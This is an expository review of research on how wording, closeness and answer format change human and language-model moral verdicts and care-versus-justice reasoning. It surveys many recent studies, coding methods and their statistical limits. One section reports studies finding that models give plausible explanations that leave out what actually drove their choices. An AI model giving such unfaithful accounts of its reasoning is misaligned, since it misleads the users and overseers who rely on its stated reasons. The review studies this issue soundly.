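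Philosophers have used framing effects to challenge moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without being inferred from anything else. McDonald and colleagues (2021) explain that this view depends on a reliable process behind those judgments, and that a process looks unreliable if it gives different answers to the same facts.

But a verdict can change without any change in orientation. Suppose someone reads the "save" version of the trolley problem and would divert the trolley because five families would lose someone and because five lives count for more than one. In the "kill" version, she would refuse because she couldn't bear to hurt the man on the side track and because nobody has the right to take his life. She gives one care reason and one justice reason each time, so her care share stays at 50. The wording could also change all her reasons without changing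 her verdict.

Andow's study bears more directly on people's reasons because it concerns what they consider morally relevant. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses research of this kind, in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about relevance. If that holds up, people's sense of which features matter may be more stable than their verdicts. But judging a feature relevant when asked about it is different from mentioning it unprompted. A reader may agree in both versions that the man's right to life matters, yet mention it only when the question contains the word "kill".

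There is therefore very little evidence on whether rewording a dilemma, by itself, changes people's moral orientation. None of these researchers reworded a dilemma without changing its facts and then reported how many care and justice considerations people gave. Ryan's 19-point gap comes closest, but it followed a group task that may have changed how participants felt about the person asking for help, so it can't be used to estimate how much rewording alone changes the share of care considerations.

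## Sorting language models' written reasons by ethical outlook

Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write plausible continuations, retain nothing between fresh conversations. Researchers can therefore give a model a dilemma as often as they like, whereas people who answer two versions may remember the first when they reach the second. Several groups have begun sorting the models' answers much as Lyons's coders sorted interviews.

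The researcher writes a prompt that describes a dilemma and asks the model for a choice and the reasons for it. A coder, which may be a person, a word-counting program or a model judge, then matches the reasons to a list of categories, such as duty, care or the greatest good. Adding up the codes over many answers gives a profile of the model, for instance 40% duty and 25% care.

In Oregon, 50 answers to the Heinz dilemma came from 50 students, while 300 answers in a study of models may come from only five models. Repeated answers show how much one model varies, but they are weak evidence about models in general.

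### Six dilemmas, five models and one coder

In *Conscience conflict?* (2025), Hota and Jokinen gave six dilemmas to five openly available models: Mistral, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. In one dilemma, a maid of honour who works for a government auditing agency discovers that the groom is embezzling millions. Breaking her confidentiality agreement could end her career. The model has to choose whether she should tell the bride discreetly, report the groom anonymously or say nothing, and then justify its choice. Each model answered each dilemma ten times, for a total of 300 answers.

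One annotator gave each answer a single code for its dominant style of reasoning. The seven codes were utilitarianism (the best overall outcome), deontology (duties and rules), virtue, care, justice, pragmatism, and conflict or uncertainty. The care code refers to Gilligan's work, but the annotator applied it to whole answers, whereas Lyons coded each consideration.

The dominant style changed with the dilemma. All five models gave mainly utilitarian reasons in a dilemma about a collapsing bridge. Diverting power from a hospital would probably save more than 50 people but put three to five patients at risk. Reasons based on virtue were prominent in a dilemma about whom to promote, especially in answers from Mistral and Phi-4. Hota and Jokinen conclude that the models have no consistent ethical orientation, which they regard as a lack of moral coherence.

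By that standard, Wark's students lacked coherence too. The six vignettes also present six different conflicts, so they test the effect of changing the content. Hota and Jokinen suggest that prompt phrasing may contribute to the shifts, but they used only one wording for each vignette.

Some of the printed options include a reason. In the promotion dilemma, the option to reveal a candidate's past mistake adds that "fairness matters", so a model could receive a justice code just by repeating the option. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge this problem.

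The list of codes may also exaggerate the shifts. Two of the sample answers concern a self-driving car that discriminates against some pedestrians. The coder labeled one, an objection to putting "personal gain over fairness", as duty and the other, which begins with "a moral and ethical responsibility", as justice. Another coder could reasonably have swapped the labels, and Lyons's scheme would code both answers as justice. Only one person coded the answers, so we have no agreement figure to show how often such swaps would occur.

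### Profiles without a reader

In Mahajan's 2025 study, *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs*, three models each answered three dilemmas ten times, and a program scored all 90 answers. The dilemmas concerned revealing that someone has a contagious disease, reporting a company's safety violations, and admitting that an AI hiring system is biased.

The program gave each answer two scores for each of eleven ethical frameworks, including care ethics and justice. The first score counted keywords associated with the framework. The second measured how closely the answer's sentences resembled three to five model sentences that express the framework. Mahajan added 0.4 times the keyword score to the similarity score, then rescaled the eleven results so that they summed to 1. For example, if care has a similarity score of 0.10 and a keyword score of 0.20, its combined score is 0.18. If the eleven scores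 of each type sum to 1, the combined scores sum to 1.4, so care's rescaled score is 0.18 / 1.4, or about 0.13.

All three models had broad profiles. Mahajan measures breadth by entropy, which is 0 if one framework makes up the whole profile and about 3.46 if all eleven have equal shares. The models averaged between 2.80 and 2.83, about the same as an even spread over seven frameworks. The models may draw on that many frameworks, but most moral sentences resemble the example sentences for several frameworks, so the method might produce a broad profile for any text. Scoring an essay by a strict follower of Kant would help distinguish these explanations.

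Keyword counts also miss context, as Mahajan points out. "Loyalty must never outweigh safety" contains the word "loyalty" but argues against giving it priority.

A clustering program sorted the answers into three groups, which Mahajan calls rule-based, balanced and pragmatic. When Mahajan removed the keyword scores and repeated the sorting, the two sets of groups had an adjusted Rand index of 0.475, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Some of the grouping therefore remained without the keyword scores, but this comparison doesn't test whether a reader would find more care reasoning in answers with high care scores.

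The concerns that the models emphasized also varied with the dilemma. Mahajan separately counted words for five safety concerns, including collective welfare, which made up 33% to 47% of the three models' safety emphasis in the disease dilemma but no more than 13% in the other two. Part of this difference may come from vocabulary that any discussion of public health would contain.

### Thirteen models at Kohlberg's highest stages

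Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hota and Jokinen. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz, and prompted them to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher. A language model then classified each of the more than 600 answers into one of Kohlberg's stages.

| Kohlberg's stage | Models' answers | Human adults, approximately |
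|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism". They argue that alignment training, in which people or other models rate a model's answers, teaches the model the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads people to it. Raters tend to reward appeals to rights and universal principles, which make up Kohlberg's highest stages. The judges had received similar training, and Kasat and colleagues concede that the judges may also respond to the language.

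Some of the figures are doubtful. The paper draws part of its human baseline from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected people's choices about self-driving cars and therefore can't show their stage of reasoning. The paper also reports that only two of the 13 models gave any Stage 4 answers, at about 11% each. Stage 4 answers would then make up less than 2% of the total, but the overall distribution puts them at 10%.

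The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a story about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues report intraclass correlations above 0.90 across dilemmas and call this consistency "near-robotic". But the version of the statistic they describe ignores any shift that affects all the models equally, so a high value would show that models keep their rank, even if every model's answers changed.

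The contrast with people also depends on the human evidence. Most of Kohlberg's own participants stayed at the same or an adjacent stage. Most of the models' answers would also meet that standard, since 86% were at Stage 5 or 6.

The two studies sorted reasons into different categories, which can help explain why one found constant shifts and the other almost none. A model might defend one choice by citing everyone's right to life and another by citing a universal duty of compassion. A judge using Kohlberg's stages could place both answers at Stage 6, while Hota and Jokinen's annotator might code the first as justice and the second as care. The studies also used different dilemmas and mostly different models, so the categories may not explain all of the difference.

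Kasat and colleagues also checked whether the models' reasons matched their choices. Overall they did, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, however, gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4. They call this "moral decoupling" and describe it as a logical inconsistency.

The charge of inconsistency depends on assigning choices to stages, but Kohlberg mainly scored the reasons people gave for their choices. The paper treats breaking a rule as the choice that fits Stages 5 and 6. Yet a doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for her autonomy follows a rule for a principled reason. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from how the researchers classified the choices.

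### When a model does the coding

Model judges can code far more answers than people can, but a large number of codes is not evidence that the codes are correct. Kasat and colleagues compared three judges, which assigned average stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. However, judges can assign the same average stage and still disagree about every answer.

Powdthavee (2026) took more precautions in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, which tested whether models' reasoning about matters such as bribery and tax evasion differed across nine languages. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini sorted the answers into five styles of reasoning, and none coded its own. Before collecting the data, Powdthavee set a minimum kappa of 0.70 for going ahead with the planned analysis.

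The judges' kappa was only 0.492, so Powdthavee didn't run the planned test and reported the coded results as exploratory. In an earlier study with two judges, kappa was 0.413 on the same dimension and ranged from 0.008 for moral purity to 0.649 for loyalty across all nine.

Simple percentage agreement would have been much higher than the kappa of 0.492. In the second study, about 74% of the answers to the institutional dilemmas fell into a single category out of five. If the rest were spread evenly over the other four, judges choosing at random in these proportions would agree about 56% of the time. The kappa would then correspond to roughly 78% agreement, not far below the 84% that Lyons reported for sorting considerations.

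Excluding a judge from coding its own answers prevents it from favouring them, but also means that different sets of judges code different models' answers. GPT-4o and Gemini coded Claude's answers, while all three judges could code Llama's. If Claude assigns one of the codes more readily than GPT-4o and Gemini do, Llama's profile will differ from Claude's even if their answers are alike.

Judges trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, so it helps to compare their codes with human ones. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested a judge that looked for 16 kinds of reason in answers to trolley-style problems. Its F1 score against human annotation was 0.82. F1 combines the share of the judge's codes that the human annotation confirmed with the share of human codes that the judge found. The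 score isn't corrected for chance, and some reasons, such as saving the greatest number of lives, are probably easier to recognize than a care orientation.

| Study | Coder | Evidence of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hota and Jokinen | One person | None |
| Mahajan | Keyword and similarity program | No comparison with human codes |
| Kasat and colleagues | Model judge, compared with two others | Similar average stages |
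| Powdthavee, second study | Three model judges | Kappa of 0.492 |
| Samway and colleagues | One model judge | F1 of 0.82 against human annotation |

### Care as a topic and care as an orientation

None of these studies applies Lyons's scheme to a model. Some use categories with similar names, so their results could be mistaken for care shares. This confusion most often comes from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that identifies recurring moral concerns. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) uses five of these concerns: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. It defines Care as sensitivity to suffering, kindness and protection, and Fairness as reciprocity, justice, rights and proportionality.

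These foundations describe what a reason is about, whereas an orientation describes how someone constructs the problem. "Everyone has an equal claim to be spared suffering" is about suffering, but it presents the problem as one of equal claims, so Lyons's coders would probably mark it as justice. "We split the money evenly because a quarrel would have ended our friendship" is about a fair division, but the purpose of the division is to preserve a relationship, which Lyons codes as care.

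Neuman and colleagues asked eight models to rank the five moral foundations. Seven put Care first, and Gemini put Fairness first. Ranking Care first does not by itself show a care orientation, because the models typically justified the ranking by saying that preventing harm and treating people reciprocally apply broadly, while loyalty depends on particular groups. That argument is impartial, and it gives less weight to the particular relationships that people with a care orientation reason from.

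A language model's answer to Hota and Jokinen's wedding dilemma shows how the two systems differ on the same text. The model chose to warn the bride. Two of its sentences refer to her trust, and the table combines them into one consideration.

| Reason | Moral foundation | Lyons's category | Lyons's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My primary responsibility is to my best friend" | Loyalty | Obligation | Justice |
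| "Saying nothing would be a betrayal of that trust" | Loyalty | Keeping a relationship | Care |
| "Prioritizing her well-being is paramount" | Care | Another's welfare | Care |

Two of the three considerations count as care in Lyons's scheme, so the care share is 67. Under moral foundations coding, the same answer has two Loyalty reasons, one Care reason and no Fairness reasons. A researcher who treated the Care foundation as the care orientation and the Fairness foundation as the justice orientation, and ignored the other foundations, would count only the Care reason and report a care share of 100.

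Hota and Jokinen coded this answer as virtue. They coded another answer about the same bride as care because it stressed the harm to her and the value of an honest relationship. However, care predominates in both answers by Lyons's method, so a study that used it might find models more consistent than Hota and Jokinen did.

A word list can show that an answer mentions suffering, but not whether the writer is responding to a particular person or applying a rule. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses one such list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which assigns words to moral foundations, and warns that using it imposes a predominantly Western framing.

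Anyone who applied Lyons's scheme to models would also have to consider answer length. In Kasat and colleagues' study, models trained for step-by-step reasoning wrote an average of 387 words, and models trained mainly for programming averaged 198. A model could look less one-sided simply because it wrote more, as a person could in a longer interview.

### Whether the reasons produced the answer

A coder can accurately describe the reasons a model gives even if those reasons had nothing to do with its choice. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models can give plausible explanations that leave out what led to their answers. They also cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found a similar problem in models trained to write out their reasoning before answering.

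Samway and colleagues tested whether language models give different kinds of reasons before a decision than after it, using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. The reasons were almost evenly divided between consequences and duties when the models gave them before deciding (about 53% consequences), but leaned towards consequences when they gave them afterwards (about 62%).

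The order changed the decisions too. On a scale from 0, for always saving the smaller group, to 1, for always saving the larger, the models scored 0.79 when they gave reasons first and 0.64 when they decided first. They cited consequences more often when they decided first, even though they saved fewer people. These results may be consistent, because the consequences could include how long someone would live or what they might contribute to society. But the types of reason a model used were more closely related to its choices when the reasons came first.

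A plausible mechanism for this is that a model generates each word from the text before it, so reasons it has already written can affect its decision. Reasons written after the decision can't have affected it, although they may still describe the process correctly. Samway and colleagues caution that their correlations don't establish causes. Even when the reasons come first, the decision may depend on something they don't include.

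Neuman and colleagues argue that the text is still worth studying, because psychologists have learned a great deal from what people say about themselves, even though people also present themselves favourably and rationalize their choices. Their categories describe the considerations in an answer, and they don't claim that those considerations caused it. Lyons's coders faced a similar limit, since an interview can't prove what caused someone's decision. The text also matters to the people who read it. Hota and Jokinen cite research in which users often rated moral guidance from advanced models as more thoughtful and trustworthy than guidance from professional ethicists.

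Researchers can also test whether a stated reason predicts a model's answer to a related problem. Neuman and colleagues gave their eight models the trolley problem, then asked whether to push a person off a footbridge to save five others. Seven models would divert the trolley, and their stated reason was mostly that this would reduce harm or save more lives. That reason applies equally to pushing the person, but only Gemini would do so. The other six models' stated reasons against pushing were that it would be direct or intentional killing, or would use a person as an instrument. Reducing harm therefore explains at most part of their first answer, and a coder who saw only that answer would have overestimated how much weight they gave to outcomes.

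## Language models when closeness and stakes change

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, a study from April 2026, tests how language models respond to a dilemma in which someone witnesses a crime and must either report the wrongdoer, whom they may know, or stay silent. The study varies how close the two people are and how high the stakes are, while keeping the conflict the same.

Each prompt describes an offence and adds that the person involved is, for example, "their colleague" or "their sibling". The researchers used four levels of closeness (stranger, acquaintance, friend and family) and four levels of severity each for fraud, assault and burglary. Fraud ranges from padding a travel claim by $20 to padding a departmental budget by $20,000, and assault ranges from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones.

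The prompt ends with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it", "Do people report it" or "Do you report it". The model must answer yes or no and give its reasoning. The researchers wrote 27 prompts for each combination of closeness, severity and question, for a total of 1,296 (4 × 4 × 3 × 27). They gave the prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1.

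### Judging, predicting and deciding

On average, the models judged reporting to be right in more than 90% of cases and chose to report in more than 90%. They predicted that people would report in only about half. For every question, all six models' reporting rates rose with severity and fell with closeness, but their predictions changed far more than their judgments or decisions.

The models' decisions match their moral judgments and not their predictions about people. The researchers call this an inconsistency, but a model can consistently predict that people will do one thing and decide on another, just as a driver can expect most people to speed on an empty road and still keep to the limit. It would be inconsistent to call reporting right and then decide against it without giving a reason, and the models seldom did that.

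People seem to show a gap between what they think is right and what they would do, which these models mostly lack. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) examines people's willingness to protect someone close to them who has committed a crime. A person may think it right to report a brother but stay silent, and expect most people to do the same.

The wording of the decision question may explain part of the difference. In the prompt, "someone" witnesses an offence by "their sibling", but the question is "Do you report it". Read literally, this question is about reporting somebody else's sibling, which gives the model little reason to be loyal. Asking about "your sibling" would have made the decision more comparable with the prediction.

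Rates above 90% also leave little room for closeness to have an effect. A model could become much less certain about reporting a parent and still answer yes every time. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a usable answer to only 82% of the decision prompts, compared with over 99% for the other two questions. If the missing answers mostly concerned relatives, its decisions would look less partial than they were.

Not all models show the same pattern, either. The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an openly available model, which differ in size and in the training they received after learning from general text.

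| OLMo version | Right to report | People report | Model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 75% | 60% |
| B | 99% | 78% | 99% |
| C | 77% | 13% | 61% |
| D | 84% | 11% | 53% |

Version A predicted that people would report more often than it judged reporting to be right. Versions C and D chose to report less often than they judged right, but more often than they predicted people would. The researchers suggest that later training may make models favour what people should do. All four versions had received such training, so comparing them can show that different kinds of training matter, but not what the models would have done without any.

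To check the predictions, four annotators assessed 80 of the scenarios. The models' predictions ranked the scenarios in nearly the same order as the human answers, with an average correlation of 0.94. But the researchers say they asked the annotators whether each case *should* be reported, so the check doesn't establish what people would do. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rank correlation (0.98) but also the largest average error in predicting how often people favoured reporting (39 percentage points).

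A match between a model's judgment and its decision may also depend on asking about the same case in almost the same words. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with the actions they selected in particular social settings and found substantial gaps. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only weak alignment between ten models' declared values and the values they enacted in scenarios. All of these decisions are also only text, and no model in the whistleblower study had a real person to report or anything to lose.

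### One burglary, two sets of values

The question also affects the reasons models give. In one example, a person witnesses their best friend burgling a home. When the researchers asked o3-mini whether reporting the friend was right, it answered yes, citing harm to others, property rights, justice and the responsibility to act. When they asked whether people report in that situation, it answered no, saying that loyalty and the conflict of "betraying a close relationship" may outweigh the legal and moral obligation.

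The researchers measured such differences with the Moral Foundations Dictionary, calculating each category's share of the moral words in an answer:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | 20% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Do people report it? | 0% | 0% | 67% | 33% |

We can reproduce these figures from the word lists. Only five words determine the first answer's profile: "harm" (Care), "theft", "rights" and "justice" (Fairness), and "protect" (Authority). Only three determine the second's: "loyalty" and "betraying" (Loyalty) and "illegal" (Authority).

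The first answer scores zero for Loyalty even though it discusses the friendship and argues that personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act. The second scores zero for Fairness even though it mentions an obligation to report. A coder using Lyons's scheme might find two care reasons (harm and danger to others) and three justice reasons in the first answer, for a care share of 40%. The second would have a care share of 50% or 67%, depending on whether the coder counts loyalty and betrayal as one reason or two, so the reversal in the table would become a modest shift.

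These answers also differ in purpose, since the model defends a judgment in the first and explains other people's behaviour in the second. A care share from the second answer would describe the model's portrayal of people, which may be too favourable. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares human ratings with those of simulated respondents in a case where a physician learns that a colleague is billing for services he didn't provide. If models have the bias its title describes, they may attribute silence to loyalty too often and to fear or self-interest too rarely.

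### Closeness, severity and the word counts

To see how the reasons changed across all the scenarios, the researchers fitted a regression for each model, question and category:

share of moral words = constant + b × closeness level + c × severity level

The slope b estimates how much a category's share changes when the wrongdoer is one step closer to the witness and severity stays the same. The slope c estimates the change for one step of severity when closeness stays the same. Loyalty's share generally rose with closeness and fell with severity, and closeness had the larger effect. The changes were clearest in the models' predictions, where Loyalty rose and Fairness fell as the relationship became closer. When the models judged or decided, the slopes were smaller and less consistent across all four categories, including Care and Authority.

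Some of this could come from words that merely describe the situation. The dictionary counts "family" as Loyalty, "assault" and "punching" as Care, "theft" and "fraud" as Fairness, and "police" as Authority. Suppose an answer about a stranger has two Care words, two Fairness words and one Authority word. If the model gives the same answer about a relative but adds the word "family", Loyalty rises from 0% to 17% and Fairness falls from 40% to 33%, although the fairness reasons are unchanged.

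The researchers repeated the analysis with Mformer, a program that estimates how likely a whole passage is to express each category, and found consistent patterns. This makes it less likely that a few odd dictionary entries produced the result. But Mformer may also respond to the topic of family, so it would be better to have people code whether an answer uses the relationship as a reason, rejects it or only mentions it. In the human pilot, the annotators' choices correlated with the models' scores at about 0.7 for Loyalty but about −0.54 for Care. Care was the most common category in the models' answers, so the disagreement affects a large part of every profile.

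### Breaking a rule for someone close

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) varies the relationship with the person who benefits from breaking a rule, rather than the person who broke it. In one scenario, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the model must choose whether to kill the gang's leader, which is the only way to save them.

GPT-4o generated up to three variations of each scenario, which Sauter and Schirmer reviewed. The consequence version of the hostage scenario adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages screaming and pleading. In the relational version, the hostages are "your family". The final set has 302 base scenarios, with 269 consequence, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations.

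Strictly speaking, all three versions change more than the wording of the dilemma. The relational version changes only the relationship. The consequence version raises the stakes by adding a benefit that the original doesn't mention, the prevention of further crimes. The emotional version mostly makes suffering more vivid, but the recording is also new evidence that the hostages are in distress.

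Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models:

- four Llama models from Meta: 2-7B, 3-8B, 3.1-8B and 3.1-70B
- Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-7B and two models built on Mistral-7B, OpenHermes-2.5 and Zephyr
- four Qwen models from Alibaba: 1.5-7B, 2-7B, 3-4B and 3-8B
- DeepSeek-LLM-7B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1
- Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic
- GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI

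Each model answered every scenario 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options. The shift is the change in how often the model chose to break the rule. For example, if a model chose to kill the leader in 30% of answers about a group of hostages and 36% of answers about "your family", the relational shift would be 6 percentage points.

Nearly every model shifted towards breaking the rule. The table gives average shifts in percentage points, with 95% intervals for people in brackets. The model averages combine the paper's group figures for the 108 scenarios that had all three variations.

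| Variation | 22 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 10 | 8 (4 to 13) |
| Emotional | 6 | 11 (4 to 18) |
| Relational | 5 | 12 (5 to 19) |

The human figures come from 132 people who answered 20 scenarios, with no one seeing more than one version of the same scenario. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that relationships influenced people most, while consequences influenced models most. However, the intervals for people overlap so much that the order of these influences is uncertain. Participants were also told to follow their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family ties over consequences.

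The models' preference for consequences is better supported. The human survey covered scenarios about four moral rules: don't kill, don't take away freedom, don't break the law, and do your duty. For those rules, the models' relational shifts averaged 4 to 8 points and their consequence shifts 8 to 11.

Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether the scenarios that changed people's responses most were the ones that changed models' responses most. For the relational variation, the correlations ranged from −0.24 for Mistral-7B to 0.47 for Qwen2-7B. Only Qwen2-7B's correlation reached about 0.45, the level at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation with 20 scenarios.

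These weak correlations don't show that models and people respond to different things. Only about 33 people saw each version of a scenario, so sampling error could account for roughly half of the differences between scenarios in how people's responses shifted. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would correlate with the human results at well below 1.

How often a model agreed with people on the original scenarios did not reliably predict how closely its shifts matched theirs. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often on the original scenarios (65%), but its correlation with their shifts was only 0.28 for the relational variation. OpenHermes agreed just 35% of the time but had the highest correlation for the emotional variation (0.61).

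Sauter and Schirmer analysed choices and didn't code reasons, so the relational shift can't tell us whether the models moved towards a care orientation.

### Newer models

Most of these models are no longer their developers' latest. In September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek has moved on to its V4 series, and in April Meta released Muse Spark as the successor to Llama 4.

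The older results don't indicate which way the new models will lean. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive to the variations, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models were more sensitive. They turned off step-by-step reasoning in their main tests, although many recent models use it by default. Turning it on reduced the relational shift from 4.7 to 3.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 6.1 to 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B.

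### Adjusting a model's sensitivity

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control the shift in Llama-3.1-8B by changing its activations, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent text. They subtracted the activations for each original scenario from those for its relational version and averaged the differences, giving more weight to pairs where the closer relationship had made rule-breaking more likely. Adding a multiple of this average to the activations for a new scenario should strengthen the effect of closeness, and subtracting it should weaken the effect.

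In 32 scenarios not used to calculate the average, each additional unit of adjustment raised the relational shift by 1.7 points. On the fitted line, the shift is about 6 points without adjustment, 14 at the strongest positive setting and −3 at the strongest negative one. The adjustments lowered scores on general tests by about 1 to 3 points.

They compared adjusting the model's activations with giving it written instructions. In one instruction, they told the model to treat everyone as having equal standing regardless of family ties, and in another, that obligations are often deeper towards people close to us. Adjusting the activations had a stronger effect than the instructions in both directions for the relational variation.

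The adjustment may not be specific to relationships, however. Sauter and Schirmer gave more weight to cases where the model became more likely to break the rule, so the average difference could partly represent rule-breaking in general. Adding it to the original scenarios, which involved no relatives, also made rule-breaking more likely. A test could use scenarios where loyalty favours keeping the rule, such as a promise to a sister that the model could break to help a stranger. If the adjustment strengthens sensitivity to relationships, it should make the model keep that promise more often.

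### A relevant fact or an unwanted preference

A model that is less willing to report a brother than a stranger for the same offence may be responding to a real moral difference, the special obligations of family. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, found that people thought less of someone who helped a stranger instead of a relative than of someone who did the opposite. When helping one did not mean passing over the other, people thought more highly of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) also found that participants rated impartial actors as less moral than partial ones.

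But these studies concern how people judge other people. A language model advises many users, and the victim of the brother's assault might be one of them. If the model helps each user protect their relatives, victims who aren't part of the conversation are worse off. Someone who thinks a sister may stay silent could still reasonably want an adviser to give the victim's interests full weight. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a personal assistant might need more sensitivity to context than a legal system, and they warn that copying human sensitivity could also copy human bias.

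The whistleblower study shows little sign of unwanted partiality, since the six models nearly always chose to report. The relational shifts in Sauter and Schirmer's study are stronger evidence that models take closeness into account, but they fit both readings. A model might shift towards saving "your family" because it weighs family obligations, or only because it has learned to associate the word "family" with making exceptions.

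A control with an irrelevant change would help separate the two, but Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had none. If a model's answers shifted nearly as much when the hostages shared your birthday as when they were your family, obligation would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also separate the label from the relationship by comparing a brother the witness has never met with a neighbour who raised her. A model that tracks obligation should protect the neighbour more, whereas one that responds to the word "brother" should protect the brother more.

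A defensible preference for relatives should shrink as the harm grows, because loyalty is a better excuse for ignoring a $20 expense claim than for ignoring a beating that breaks bones. The whistleblower study has the scenarios to test this, but its regressions estimate the effects of closeness and severity separately, so they don't show whether the effect of closeness depends on severity. The preference should also shrink when the witness is an auditor or a police officer, whose job requires impartiality.

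Switching the user's place in the story would also help. In one version, the user's brother has committed the assault. In the other, the user is the victim, and the only witness is the attacker's sister. If a model's answers follow the principle that people may protect their siblings, it should judge the attacker's sister as leniently as it judges the user. If it excuses silence only when the user benefits, it is favoring the user in a way that family obligation can't explain.

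## Language models when only the wording, language or answer format changes

Researchers have also tested language models by keeping a dilemma's story the same and changing only the question, the answer options or the language. Most of these studies recorded only the models' choices. These choices can show that a verdict depends on wording, but only a model's reasons are direct evidence of its orientation. The studies below on yes-no questions and self-driving cars examine choices, while a comparison of six languages examines both choices and reasons.

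### No to both questions

Suppose someone asks a model whether it approves of Heinz stealing the drug and, in a new conversation, whether it opposes the theft. If the model answers "no" both times, neither answer reveals its view. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on this yes-no bias and on omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by not acting. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports that the models in the 2025 study gave the same answer to opposite questions far more often than human sensitivity to framing would predict, and did so consistently over repeated attempts.

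Huang took 20 dilemmas from that study and left 19 of the stories unchanged. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. He gave them to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some at several levels of reasoning, and collected about 1.35 million answers. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

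The basic comparison changes one word, from "approve" to "oppose". Let p+ be the chance that a model picks the greater-good course when doing so takes a "yes", and p− the chance when it takes a "no". Then:

stance = p+ + p− − 1

bias = p+ − p−

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. If a model picks the greater-good option 30% of the time when that requires answering "yes" and 90% of the time when it requires answering "no", its stance is 0.2 and its bias is −0.6. A coherent model says "yes" to half of these paired questions, since approving of something means not opposing it. A bias of −0.6 means the model says "yes" to only 20% of them.

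### Word, position and verdict

A model may keep answering "no" because it favours the word itself, because it favours whichever option comes last in "yes or no", or because it tends to reject whatever the question proposes.

To separate the effect of the word from that of its position, Huang measured the bias with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two results is the word effect, and half the difference is the position effect. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "no" about 95% of the time when "yes" came first (a bias of −0.91) and 74% of the time when "no" came first (a bias of about −0.48). The word effect is therefore −0.70 and the position effect −0.21.

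To test whether models prefer affirming or rejecting, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters. In some prompts "A" stood for yes and "B" for no, and in others the reverse. Huang also varied the order and the verb, so that a preference for a letter or a position would cancel out. The remaining preference, the verdict effect, is positive when a model tends to affirm whatever the question proposes.

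The table shows each model's effects with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, except for the two Gemini models, which Huang tested only with high reasoning.

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
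| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

These figures show that yes-no bias can be very large and that the term covers several different effects. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 favour a particular word and a particular position on the page. Luna shows almost no bias with "yes" and "no", but it affirms about 71% of the time when letters stand for the answers.

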